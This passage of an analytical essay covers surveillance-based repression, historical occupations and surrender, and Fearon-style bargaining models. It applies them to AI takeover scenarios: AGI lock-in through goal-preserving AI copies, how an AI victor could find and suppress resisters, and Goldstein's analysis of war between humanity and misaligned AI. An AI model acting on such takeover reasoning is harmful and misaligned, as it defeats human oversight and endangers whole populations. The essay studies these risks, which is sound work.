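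In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, officials have detained large numbers of people flagged by a surveillance system. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. According to a Chinese government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, which together made up about two-thirds of those flagged.

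The platform still needed police to staff checkpoints and officials to visit homes, enter much of the data and question suspects. Its output is not evidence of its accuracy, because an arrest does not prove that the person was planning anything. The Chinese study of unrest provides little evidence about Xinjiang, because its main analysis leaves out contracts from provincial governments, which issued almost 40% of the security agencies' AI contracts there.

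### Hiding, false data and silence

The effect of surveillance may fade. By 2017 the Golden Shield's pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggested that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. The first would be a lasting success for the government, while the second would mean that the system worked for only about four years.

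Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people who feel watched regulate their own behaviour and keep an eye on one another, but that this effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of disobeying. The argument applies best to everyday rules, since someone who gets used to a camera may start to ignore a minor regulation without joining a rebellion.

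Resisters can also change what the system records. They can pass messages by hand, or give a phone to a friend who carries it to work while the owner goes elsewhere. But a phone that never moves can look suspicious, so a well-equipped ruler may learn something from the attempt to hide. Resisters who give up their phones also lose much of their ability to coordinate, as in Pakistan.

Some false data comes from the ruler's own side. An official with a quota of suspects can invent some, and a neighbour can report a rival. The Stasi generally rejected people who volunteered as informers, which may have kept out some who had a grudge. Software has no personal motive to accuse anyone, but a program trained on past arrests will flag the kinds of people the police used to arrest, including members of any innocent groups they routinely picked on. The police then find more suspects in those groups,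 and the new arrests seem to confirm the program's predictions.

Fear also reduces honest information. People who expect punishment for criticism praise the government instead, and a ruler who hears only praise cannot tell loyalty from fear. Xu argues that repression can worsen this problem in the long run, so governments have a reason to keep repression inconspicuous. Some researchers think that news of local unrest helps Beijing learn of problems that local officials would rather hide. A system that prevented all protest would remove that source of information too.

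In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) report two survey experiments in China, with over 2,000 respondents, on four increasingly intrusive forms of digital control. They argue that people weigh risks against benefits, and that their reaction depends on how intrusive a measure is and whether they know the state intends it for control. A ruler might therefore meet less opposition by presenting cameras as protection against crime. However, people living under an authoritarian government may hide their opposition in surveys, just as they may hide it from the ruler.

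When people are afraid to say what they think, AI could partly compensate by inferring their opinions from what they buy, read or search for. But those inferences need checking against what people really think, which is hard to find out when they are afraid. This problem matters less to a ruler who only wants to prevent an uprising than to one who also wants accurate information about other problems, such as why a harvest failed.

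### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, officials changed their minds, the people rose up or a foreign army arrived. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes. They use "lock-in" to mean that some feature of society, such as a ruler's goals, becomes almost impossible to change.

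The argument starts with preserving the ruler's goals. A human successor may want something different, but AI systems can store a detailed description of the ruler's wishes, or copies of an AI that holds them, in many places. Computers can compare the copies and repair any that change. Suppose there are three copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in a given year, and two intact copies can always repair the third. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more copies fail in the same year is about three in a million.

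AI systems with those goals would then replace the officials, soldiers and police, so that no generation of staff could gradually turn against the regime. They would watch the population for resistance and one another for faults. Copies in distant places would protect the regime against natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

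That condition about the world's powers is hard to meet. A dictator of one country would still face rival states with AI of their own, and surveillance at home would not stop a foreign army. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes one way power might become concentrated enough, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. But the paper presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

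An AI's goals may also be harder to preserve than the file that stores it. The goals might survive unchanged if the AI kept them in a separate part that learning could not alter. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. If advanced AI works similarly, an AI that keeps learning might drift from its original goals, while one that stops learning might fail to handle new threats. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest keeping an unchanged copy to consult on hard questions. The copy would guard against gradual drift, but it might misjudge situations its makers did not foresee. Comparing copies would also not reveal a flaw that all of them had from the start.

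Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of the lock-in idea, named it in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later treated the argument much more fully, but no one can test a claim about millions of years.

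The Chinese and Pakistani programmes reduced unrest or violence for some years, with people still making arrests or choosing targets. This is far from showing that surveillance could keep a regime in power forever. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the annual risk below 0.07%. Ruling until everyone now alive has died is far easier than ruling forever, and would require neither perfect copies nor control of the whole world.

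## Comparing past conquests: when resistance stopped and when it went on

Some defeated populations have stopped fighting within weeks, while others have fought on for years against many more troops per inhabitant. The table compares six conquests on the same questions. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) gives the troop numbers for Germany, Japan and Iraq. *Huachuca Illustrated* (1999), the magazine of a US Army museum in Arizona, gives those for the pursuit of the Apache leader Geronimo. The ratios are these numbers divided by the approximate population at the time.

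| Conquest | Who surrendered | Soldiers per 1,000 people | Refuge or outside help | How long fighting went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Germany, from 1945 | The high command, unconditionally | 9 | None | A few months of scattered attacks |
| Japan, from 1945 | The emperor and his government | 6 | None | Hardly any in Japan itself |
| Iraq, from 2003 | Nobody | 6 | Help and routes through Syria and Iran | More than eight years |
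| Western Ukraine and the Baltic states, from 1944 | Nobody who could speak for all the fighters | Varied too much for one figure | Forests, and a little foreign help | Nearly ten years |
| The Boer republics in southern Africa, from 1900 | The Boer leaders, on terms, at the end | 150 | Open country, and sympathisers in the Cape | Almost two years |
| Geronimo's band, from 1885 | Its leaders, on terms | About 100 soldiers for each Apache | Mountains in Mexico | Sixteen months |

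The number of occupying soldiers explains little of the difference. Japan and Iraq each had about 6 per 1,000 people near the start, with opposite results. Britain had about 25 times as many per inhabitant in the Boer republics, and the fighting there still lasted almost two years. The British figure is based on 250,000 troops and 1.66 million people of all races, and is somewhat too high because part of the army was in neighbouring colonies. Conquerors send more soldiers where resistance is stronger, so the comparison can't show that extra troops are useless.

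### Surrender by an authority that soldiers obeyed

The German high command surrendered unconditionally in May 1945, a week after Hitler's death, by which time Allied armies held most of the country. The Nazi leadership had prepared a guerrilla organisation called Werwolf, which murdered the American-appointed mayor of Aachen but faded within months. The Americans captured the Nazi Party's membership files, which made the regime's supporters unusually easy to identify.

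An order to surrender works only on people who believe it is real. Japan's emperor gave the order in a broadcast on August 15, 1945. A group of officers occupied the palace grounds the night before to prevent the broadcast, but they failed. Several million soldiers laid down their arms, including large undefeated armies in China and South-East Asia. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, who was hiding on a Philippine island, dismissed leaflets about the end of the war as enemy tricks. He came out in 1974, after his former commander flew in and relieved him of duty.

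The Allies promised Germany nothing, but in July 1945 they declared that Japan's soldiers could go home and that the occupation would end once the country had a peaceful government. They also let the emperor stay, under the authority of the American commander, which Edelstein credits with reducing opposition. Allied bombing had killed several hundred thousand civilians in each country before it surrendered.

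Edelstein explains the calm that followed by three conditions. People in ruined countries accepted that they needed help to rebuild, the occupiers could credibly promise to leave, and occupier and occupied both feared the Soviet Union. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany, recalled that the Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where that fear was strongest, but met criticism elsewhere.

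This may better explain why West Germans became allies than why Germans stopped fighting. Germans in the Soviet zone had much less reason to welcome their occupiers, yet no lasting guerrilla war developed there either. East Germans rose up in 1953 through strikes and demonstrations, which Soviet tanks quickly ended. Exhaustion, a surrender that soldiers obeyed and an overwhelming army nearby may have been enough to end armed resistance without any goodwill toward the occupiers.

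### Victory without surrender

US forces took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks after invading Iraq, but no Iraqi government surrendered. Saddam Hussein hid until December. Most of his soldiers went home, many with their weapons.

Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, studied two centuries of governments overthrown by foreign powers and treats this "military disintegration" as one of two main reasons these overthrows go wrong. A beaten army breaks up, its members scatter across the country, and some become the core of an insurgency. An early review of the book, Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), notes that the Iraqi army had already fallen apart before Paul Bremer, the American administrator, formally disbanded it. His decree made matters worse, but not issuing it would not by itself have brought the soldiers back to their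 barracks.

A complete victory can therefore destroy the only organisation able to order a surrender. If the drones in the island example had killed the whole government in the first hour, the general might have found nobody whose order to surrender the remaining soldiers would obey.

Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an extract from an essay by Downes, adds that people who lose a privileged position often fight to get it back, as Sunni former soldiers did in Iraq. But Shia militias also fought the Americans, even though Saddam's fall had improved their community's position, so lost status explains only part of the war. A year after the invasion, Edelstein saw none of his three conditions in place. Many Iraqis had never thought an occupation necessary, the worst threats were internal, and few trusted the American promise to hand power to an independent government.

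Violence in Iraq fell steeply from 2007, after American commanders began paying Sunni fighters, many of them former insurgents, to turn against al-Qaeda. About 100,000 people eventually joined these local forces. Historians still argue about how much the payments achieved, because the United States sent some 30,000 extra troops during the same months and sectarian killing had already emptied many mixed neighbourhoods in Baghdad. The Iraqi government later gave permanent security jobs to only a minority of the men. In 2014, less than three years after the Americans left, Islamic State captured Mosul.

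Nearly 4,500 American soldiers had died by the withdrawal in December 2011. Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles reports of individual deaths, had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by then.

### Removing the people around the fighters

In southern Africa, the Soviet borderlands and Arizona, the victors often couldn't find the fighters, but they could find the fighters' relatives and neighbours.

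**The Boer republics.** Britain had taken the capitals of the Transvaal and the Orange Free State by June 1900, and soon annexed both republics. The Boers, mostly farmers who fought on horseback, split into small groups that attacked railways and got food and news from the farms. British columns burned about 30,000 farmhouses and moved the families into camps. The army also divided the countryside with barbed wire and some 8,000 small forts.

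In an official count, P. L. A. Goldman, the Transvaal's archivist, found that 27,927 Boers had died in the camps, about four-fifths of them children under 16. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. About 21,000 Boer fighters surrendered at the end of the war, fewer than the number of Boers who had died in the camps.

It isn't clear that the camps shortened the war. They cut the fighters off from supplies, but also freed them from looking after their families. In December 1901 the British commander, Lord Kitchener, told his columns to stop bringing families in. When several Boer leaders later argued for peace, they cited the misery of women and children left in the open. Kitchener had other advantages by then, including more than 5,000 Boers who had changed sides and knew how the commandos moved.

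The Boer delegates accepted British terms in May 1902 by 54 votes to 6. They gave up independence in return for £3 million towards rebuilding, an amnesty for most fighters and a promise of eventual self-government. Britain also agreed not to decide whether Black Africans could vote until after self-government, a concession that hurt people who had no seat at the talks. By 1907 Louis Botha, a former Boer general, was prime minister of the Transvaal. More than 11,000 Boers rebelled in 1914, but Botha, by then prime minister of South Africa, put down the rebellion largely with Afrikaner troops.

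**Western Ukraine and the Baltic states.** From 1944, the Red Army drove out the Germans, and nationalist partisans took to the forests. The largest force, the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, had massacred tens of thousands of Polish civilians. The Soviet Union had abolished the Baltic governments in 1940 and never recognised a Ukrainian one, so no authority could have surrendered for everyone. Moscow instead offered individuals amnesty, and tens of thousands of people gave themselves up.

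According to a May 1953 resolution by the Soviet leadership, the authorities killed more than 153,000 people, arrested more than 134,000 and deported more than 203,000 while suppressing resistance in western Ukraine between 1944 and 1952. The number killed probably includes many who were not insurgents, because police units had a strong incentive to report dead civilians as bandits. In March 1949 the authorities also deported over 90,000 people from the three Baltic states within a few days, most of them women, children and the elderly.

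Deportation removed families who fed the partisans, and it frightened the families who remained. Collective farming then put the remaining food under state control. Police recruited both informers and captured partisans, and sent out groups disguised as insurgents, so a villager who gave bread to a stranger couldn't tell which side the stranger was on. Britain and the United States landed a few agents, but Soviet counter-intelligence caught or turned most of them. By about 1953 little organised fighting remained.

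These methods kept the Soviets in control until 1990 and 1991, which is what matters most to a ruler. But they didn't remove the wish for independence, and the Baltic states were among the first to leave when Moscow weakened.

In May 1885 Geronimo left an Arizona reservation with a group of Chiricahua Apaches. American Heritage quotes a lieutenant who counted 35 men, 8 older boys and 101 women and children, with no base and no supplies except what they could take. By the last months of the campaign, the army was looking for about 40 people.

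Estimates of the pursuing force vary. The lieutenant remembered 5,000 regular and irregular troops. Roos (2019), in *How Geronimo Eluded Death and Capture for 25 Years*, adds 3,000 Mexican soldiers and says the American troops made up nearly a quarter of the US Army. The army's return for late June 1886 listed 3,979 men, including 181 Indian scouts. All were in the 80,000-square-mile theatre, but many were guarding settlements or waterholes rather than taking part in the pursuit.

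Fifteen people died on the army's side in the campaign, and perhaps a dozen on Geronimo's. According to the army, his band and others had also killed 73 civilians in Arizona and New Mexico by January 1886. Soldiers watched the border country from mountain peaks and used mirrors to flash 2,264 messages across Arizona, but the band stayed mostly in Mexico, in mountains too rough for cavalry. Infantry once surprised its camp and captured everything there, but the people escaped.

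Two Apache scouts, Martine and Kayitah, found Geronimo in August 1886. Geronimo's men might have shot them, but Kayitah had a cousin in the camp, who called out to them from a rock. General George Crook, who had commanded the earlier part of the campaign, thought his Chiricahua scouts were more useful than all his other troops combined. Kayitah's family tie supports his view, because it helped the scouts approach the camp safely, which the army's signal mirrors could not have done.

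Lieutenant Charles Gatewood followed the scouts in and told the band they could either be sent to Florida, to join their relatives and await the president's decision, or fight to the end. Geronimo demanded to return to the reservation, then learned that the army had removed the 400 to 500 Chiricahuas who had stayed there in peace. Huachuca Illustrated describes that removal, which cut him off from family and reinforcements, as one of the most persuasive arguments for surrender. Geronimo also trusted the Americans more than the Mexicans, who he expected would murder him.

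That trust was only partly justified. One officer later wrote that General Nelson Miles, Crook's successor, had hinted that the prisoners should die before they reached him. President Grover Cleveland wanted civil courts to try Geronimo, but an aide to Miles kept the president's telegram in his pocket until the train to Florida had left. According to the National Park Service's *Post Apache Wars*, Miles had decided that he didn't have to keep his promises to Geronimo because Geronimo had broken earlier ones. The men did not see their families for over two years. Martine and Kayitah, who had ended the war for the army, were imprisoned with the other Chiricahuas. The Chiricahuas remained prisoners of war for 27 years, and their number fell from about 500 to 261.

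### What larger samples add

Edelstein examined 24 completed occupations since 1815 and judged 7 of them successes, 4 mixed and 13 failures. In 13 of the 24, the population saw no need for help, and 11 of those occupations failed. In 7, the occupier and the population perceived a common external threat, and all of those succeeded at least partly. But those 7 all date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from whatever else was unusual about those years. Edelstein also acknowledges that the conditions he links to success are partly effects of it, because a well-run occupation makes people more willing to believe that they need it.

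Edelstein's definition of failure matters more for judging domination. He counts an occupation as successful if it secured enough of the occupier's interests to justify the burden. By that standard Britain failed in Egypt after 72 years, the United States failed in the Philippines after 47, and Israel was failing in the West Bank and Gaza, although all three had kept control for decades. A victor with cheap machines could count the same result as a success, since much of the burden Edelstein counts is money, soldiers and time.

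Edelstein's sample also leaves out rulers who meant to stay, because he defines occupation as temporary control. His definition excludes annexations, colonies and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. The Boer and Soviet cases therefore fall outside his figures, although they come closer to what a ruler seeking permanent control would attempt.

Many conquerors try to avoid a long occupation by installing a local ruler. According to Bunk's extract, more than 40% of the states where foreigners changed the regime had a civil war within ten years. Downes blames both military disintegration and "competing principals". A ruler who owes his position to a foreign patron has to satisfy both the patron and his own people, and pleasing one may lead the other to remove him. An automated force could make a popular overthrow less likely by protecting an unpopular ruler without local soldiers. But it would increase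 the danger of removal by the patron, because whoever controlled the machines could replace him at will.

The 40% figure needs a comparison, because the weak states that are easiest to overthrow are also more likely than most to have civil wars anyway. Downes's book concludes that regime change raises the risk, but scholars have questioned the methods that he and others use. In a reply published by Boston Review, the political scientist James Fearon doubted that an imposed leader's survival in office is a good test of whether the intervention served American interests. A review from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, criticised a related study by Downes and Jonathan Monten for leaving out so many attempts, including failed ones, that its results might not hold in a larger sample.

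What defeated states do next is also in dispute. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026), a statistical study published in August, compares states that suffered an absolute defeat, such as an imposed government or the loss of statehood, with states that suffered a limited one. The absolutely defeated states were less likely to use force again, and when they did, they tended to use it against someone other than the victor. According to the study, this effect is likely to be short-lived, because it comes from a reduced capacity to fight, which states can rebuild.

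*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) found that imposing a new regime damages relations with the victor more often than it improves them. This finding and the August study's can both be true if a beaten state resents the victor but lacks the means to attack. Downes's book finds that regime change does not make conflict between the two states less likely, which is harder to reconcile with the August study. Different comparison groups may explain some of the disagreement.

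These findings all concern relations between states, so they provide little evidence about sabotage and other resistance inside a conquered country. After 2003, thousands of Iraqis fought American troops, but a dataset of wars between states could record this period as peace because Iraq's new government did not attack the United States.

### What victory does to the winner's own country

A government that defeats an enemy with an automated force will still command that force at home afterwards. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) compared democracy in countries that entered 135 conflicts since 1948 with democracy in countries in the same region that stayed at peace. They averaged five expert-coded indexes, which cover such things as clean elections and limits on the executive. The measure fell by about 3% when conflict began and was 13% lower than in the peaceful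 countries ten years later. The median conflict lasted three years, so much of the decline came after the fighting ended.

Democracy declined sharply and stayed low where governments won, but did not deteriorate where they lost. Across the whole sample, governments censored the media more, purged judges and restricted the freedom to form associations. In the year a conflict began, the chance that a country suspended its constitution rose by 16 percentage points from the usual 5% or so.

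Benmelech and Monteiro found no military reason for governments to become more autocratic during a war, since those that did were no more likely to win. They conclude that war gives leaders an opportunity to take powers they could not have taken in peacetime. That fits the worry about a president with loyal drones, who would have both the opportunity and the means to take such powers.

This effect appeared only in civil conflicts, not in wars between states, and was concentrated in ethnically divided countries and those fighting for the first time. Democracies with low government spending, the study's indicator of a weak state, accounted for the decline, so the finding is weaker evidence about the rich countries that lead in AI. Only 35% of the conflicts, about 47, ended in a clear victory for one side, and victory was not random. A government strong enough to win may also be strong enough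 to silence its critics, while a defeated government may lose office before it can do so.

### The limits of the comparison

Historians remember Geronimo because his escape was extraordinary. Hundreds of small bands that gave up after a week left hardly any record, so famous cases exaggerate how long a few dozen people can usually hold out. Famous cases can also exaggerate how readily defeated countries cooperate. Germany and Japan became allies within a decade of their defeat, but Edelstein's wider sample suggests that this is rare.

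The causes also tend to occur together. Germany in 1945 had a recognised surrender, ruined cities, a neighbour it feared, a large garrison, and an educated workforce with an industrial economy to rebuild. Iraq in 2003 lacked at least the first three, so comparing the two countries can't show which difference mattered. Lyall and Wilson's comparison of many wars handles this problem better, though its margins of error were wide.

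The Soviet Union beat its insurgents and the United States failed to end the fighting in Iraq, but factors other than Soviet brutality may explain the difference. The Soviet Union bordered the territory, intended to keep it, and faced partisans with almost no foreign support. In Afghanistan in the 1980s it also used great violence, but the insurgents had American weapons and a refuge in Pakistan, and Soviet forces withdrew after nine years.

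One pattern holds up fairly well despite these doubts. Fighting stopped quickly only where leaders the fighters obeyed told them to stop. Elsewhere it stopped after the victor removed the people who sheltered the fighters, offered terms that some fighters could accept, or did both.

### What changes if the victor is an AI

Human victors stopped or compromised partly because continuing to fight hurt them. Fort Huachuca discharged 89 soldiers for disability in 1886, many of them worn out by the chase in the mountains. In 1901 the welfare campaigner Emily Hobhouse described what she had seen in Britain's camps for Boer civilians, and the outcry forced the government to send a commission and improve conditions. American voters turned against the war in Iraq. An AI commanding its own force would lose machines instead of soldiers and would have no voters to answer to. A human ruler with an automated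 force would be in much the same position, as long as nobody at home could remove him.

The victors also wanted something from the people they had beaten. Britain needed the Transvaal's gold mines working again. The Soviet Union took grain from the villages it terrorised and put deportees to work in forests and mines. The United States rebuilt German and Japanese industry largely to gain strong allies against the Soviet Union. An AI would have similar reasons for restraint only while it needed human workers, or allies against a rival.

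Whether resisters could find refuge would depend on how far the victory extended. Geronimo could retreat to Mexico and the Iraqi insurgents to Syria, but people under an AI that controlled every country would have no border to cross. Mountains and forests would also protect them less. The heat and rough ground that broke down the cavalry's horses would not stop a drone, and aircraft with thermal cameras could watch a canyon all night.

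An AI would still face part of the identification problem. Martine and Kayitah succeeded because they knew the country and had a relative in the camp, and Soviet police relied heavily on captured partisans who could name the others. An AI could try to recruit such people, or to infer the same relationships from old phone records. It could also avoid the problem by removing whole families, as the British and Soviet authorities did, but without needing thousands of people to burn the farms and load the trains.

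AI could make surrender harder to arrange, even for a victor that wanted it. If an AI could imitate any president's voice, people would have good reason to doubt every broadcast telling them to lay down their arms. Long before this was possible, the Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda held out for 29 years after his country's surrender because he suspected that the leaflets announcing it were forged.

Some victors have also won without ending all resistance. Seven Apaches slipped away from the army's camp a few days after Geronimo's surrender, and people in the Mexican state of Sonora blamed them for thefts and killings for the next thirty years. August Sabbe, one of the last Estonian partisans, hid in the forest until 1978, when he died as the KGB tried to arrest him. The partisan war had ended about 25 years earlier, and his resistance did not affect Soviet control of Estonia.

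## Working out whether victor and defeated could settle

A beaten side that can still fight has something to bargain with. Paul Kecskemeti, a researcher at RAND, based his 1958 book *Strategic Surrender* on this idea. He defined surrender as an agreement between winner and loser to "dispense with a last round of fighting". The loser avoids a rout, and the winner gets what it wants without fighting the final battles. Kecskemeti examined four surrenders of the Second World War. Amrine (1958), in a review also titled *Strategic Surrender*, agreed that even shattered Germany and demoralised France had some bargaining power.

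In June 1940 France still had a navy and an overseas empire from which it might have fought on. It gave up that option and kept a partly sovereign government, while Germany avoided a slow final campaign. *Concluding a War*, another review of the book, objected that the French capitulation was in effect total defeat, and that only the later Allied victory saved France from the consequences. The objection has some force, since the 1940 terms did not stop German troops from occupying the rest of France in November 1942.

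Germany got no promises in 1945, but Admiral Karl Dönitz's caretaker government stalled while its troops in the east kept fighting. Kecskemeti estimated that two and a half to three million German soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance in that time. This gain depended much less on a victor later keeping its word than the French terms did.

Kecskemeti also considered a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's significant forces. Amrine notes that the loser would then have almost no bargaining power. If drones destroyed an army in four days, its government might be in nearly the same position.

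### The range of possible deals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight when both would do better to agree on the likely outcome and avoid the destruction. In his model, if sides A and B fight, A wins the whole stake with probability *p*. Whoever wins, fighting causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as fractions of the stake. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total losses from fighting.

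On the second day of the invasion, the island republic's army still has some missiles. Suppose control of the island, including everything it will ever yield, is worth 100. The general would win with probability 0.95, and further war would do damage worth 3 to him and 4 to the islanders. Fighting on is therefore worth 95 − 3 = 92 to him and 5 − 4 = 1 to them. Both sides would do better with a deal that gives the islanders between 1 and 8, which leaves the general more than 92. The model does not determine which share they would agree on.

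The upper limit of 8 is made up of 5 for the islanders' 5% chance of winning and 3 for what the general would lose in beating them. After a decisive victory, the islanders have no chance of winning, so the upper limit depends only on the losses they can still inflict. The table shows how the range changes with other invented values.

| Situation | Least the islanders would accept | Most the general would offer | Deals that beat fighting |
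|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 1 | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Fighting would cost the general 6 instead of 3 | 1 | 11 | 1 to 11 |
| The islanders wrongly put their own chance at 13% | 9 | 8 | None |
| The islanders value revenge at 10 | 11 | 8 | None |
| The general is certain to win | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| He is certain to win, and fighting would cost him only 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Here, a disagreement of eight percentage points about the odds of winning is enough to rule out a deal, because the total cost of fighting is only 7. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree about the odds. But leaders often have different information and reasons to hide it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plan of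 attack, because doing so might have ruined the plan.

Fighting tends to correct such errors, though only through further losses. But Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, points out that the evidence is hard to interpret during a war. Germany's early successes against the Soviet Union in 1941, for example, turned out to be steps towards defeat.

Even two well-informed sides may not settle right away. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which both sides know everything relevant and fighting only harms them, and finds that they may still fight for a while before settling. Many settlements are possible, some much worse for one side than others. If each side expects to get its worst settlement by making a serious offer too early, both hold out. The result requires patient players, and it shows that such a war is possible but not how common it would be.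 Slantchev concludes that a major reason fighting stops is that one side loses its ability to hurt the other. The islanders' missiles could therefore prolong the war, as well as earn them better terms.

*War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is rather like explaining a coin toss. Fearon's model is more useful for judging what would hinder a settlement than for predicting whether one will happen.

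### When the victor keeps growing

Suppose the two sides agree to a truce that gives the islanders 5% of the island's yield for ever. A year later, the general's factories have delivered enough drones that he is certain to win. The islanders would now lose 4 by fighting and gain nothing, so they would accept any demand he made. He would still give up as much as 3 to avoid a war, but he doesn't need to, because their threat to fight is no longer believable and he can take everything back.

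The islanders can work this out before they sign. If the whole future of the island is worth 100, one year's yield is worth about 1, and 5% of that yield is worth about 0.05. Fighting today is worth 1 to them. Even the island's entire yield for the year would only match that, so they may choose to fight now, although both sides would prefer a permanent 5% share, worth 5. This commitment problem arises even if the general is sincere, because the islanders know he will later have both the power and a reason to break the deal. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

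Whether the two sides can settle depends heavily on how fast the general's chance of winning rises. If it rose by only half a percentage point a year, he could prevent the war by giving the islanders a little over half the yield in each of the first two years. After that, they would have nothing to gain by fighting, and they would end up with nothing despite avoiding the war. A peaceful settlement in this model therefore need not be good for the weaker side.

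Surprise attacks create a similar problem. Suppose striking first would raise the general's chance of winning to 99%, while letting the islanders strike first would lower it to 91%. He would want at least 96 to hold off attacking, and the islanders would concede at most 95. No truce would hold, though both sides would prefer one. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause war on their own, and thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Robert Powell (2006) traces surprise attacks, preventive wars and disputes over strategic territory to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

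Disarmament can be such a shift. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The saboteurs who remain after the general's victory face the same choice about whether to give up their explosives. Fearon's later work suggests that disputes over such things lead to war only if a single concession would sharply change the odds. If the saboteurs could hand over one crate at a time and receive something for each, neither side would have to trust the other with much at once.

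The defeated must receive things that the general can't easily take back. Passage to a safe country for their families is worth more than a promise of good treatment, and money already in a foreign bank is worth more than a pension from him. The general could also give up part of his advantage. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. A third country could guarantee the terms, as Tuck suggests.

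Most of these remedies require a place the victor cannot reach. If a ruler or an AI controlled every country, there would be no safe port, independent bank or outside guarantor. It might still keep its promises to early opponents to encourage later ones to surrender, but that reason would not apply to the last opponent.

### Bargaining between people and an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein applies this model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have goals at odds with ours, can reason strategically, and have broadly human-level power. He expects such a conflict to be harder to settle than an ordinary war, for reasons that correspond to the problems above.

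Neither side would have a good basis for estimating its odds of winning. Tests of AI ability don't measure the chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Wars between people may be a poor guide, since biological weapons, for example, may not affect software. An AI might also draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. Goldstein worries that many people would see no need to bargain with AI systems because they would assume AI could only ever be an obedient tool. An AI could demonstrate its strength, for example by shutting down a power station, but this might reveal the flaw it had used. Japan had the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. After a decisive victory, much of this uncertainty would disappear because everyone would know who had won, but the victor might still not know how much damage the survivors could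 do.

Shifts in power between people and AI could be larger than any between human states. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to speed this up by improving themselves. Agreements on the obvious subjects for negotiation would shift power further. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker, while one granted even a limited right to improve itself would have more power to demand an unlimited right.

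The two sides might also fail to limit a war once it had begun. Goldstein uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an obvious stopping place that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

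Shared vulnerabilities help people reach that level of confidence. A government that spares enemy cities or feeds its prisoners can hope that its enemy will do the same. An AI may have no civilians, cities or soldiers who could be captured, so people would have little to offer in return for their own safety. Its data centres may also be in human cities, where it would be hard to attack them without harming people.

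Goldstein suggests ways to create the missing parallels. Each side could publish a "price list" that matched every human city with a computing cluster, though this would work only while people could still reach the clusters. Or people could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. This would provide a border, but it would also give the AI a secure base, which could cause the kind of power shift Goldstein warns about.

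Goldstein's argument applies only to a wide middle range of AI power. People who step on an ant-hill lose almost nothing in the conflict, and he thinks bargaining models stop being useful once one side is that much stronger. The bottom row of the table shows how such an imbalance affects the weaker side's share. His paper is therefore a better guide to bargaining before or during a war than to bargaining after an AI has won decisively. One reader of his summary on the forum LessWrong doubted that the middle range is wide. Another compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison fits an AI that would do the same thing whatever people offered or threatened, but not one that plans around their responses.

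### Compromise or conquest

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, is more hopeful. In April 2024 he debated Wei Dai, a computer scientist, in the comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett argued that AIs would probably compromise with people, because war usually costs more and is riskier than trade for rational parties who can negotiate. He didn't think the AIs would need to share human values for this to happen, since economic models often assume that people care nothing for strangers and still don't predict constant war.

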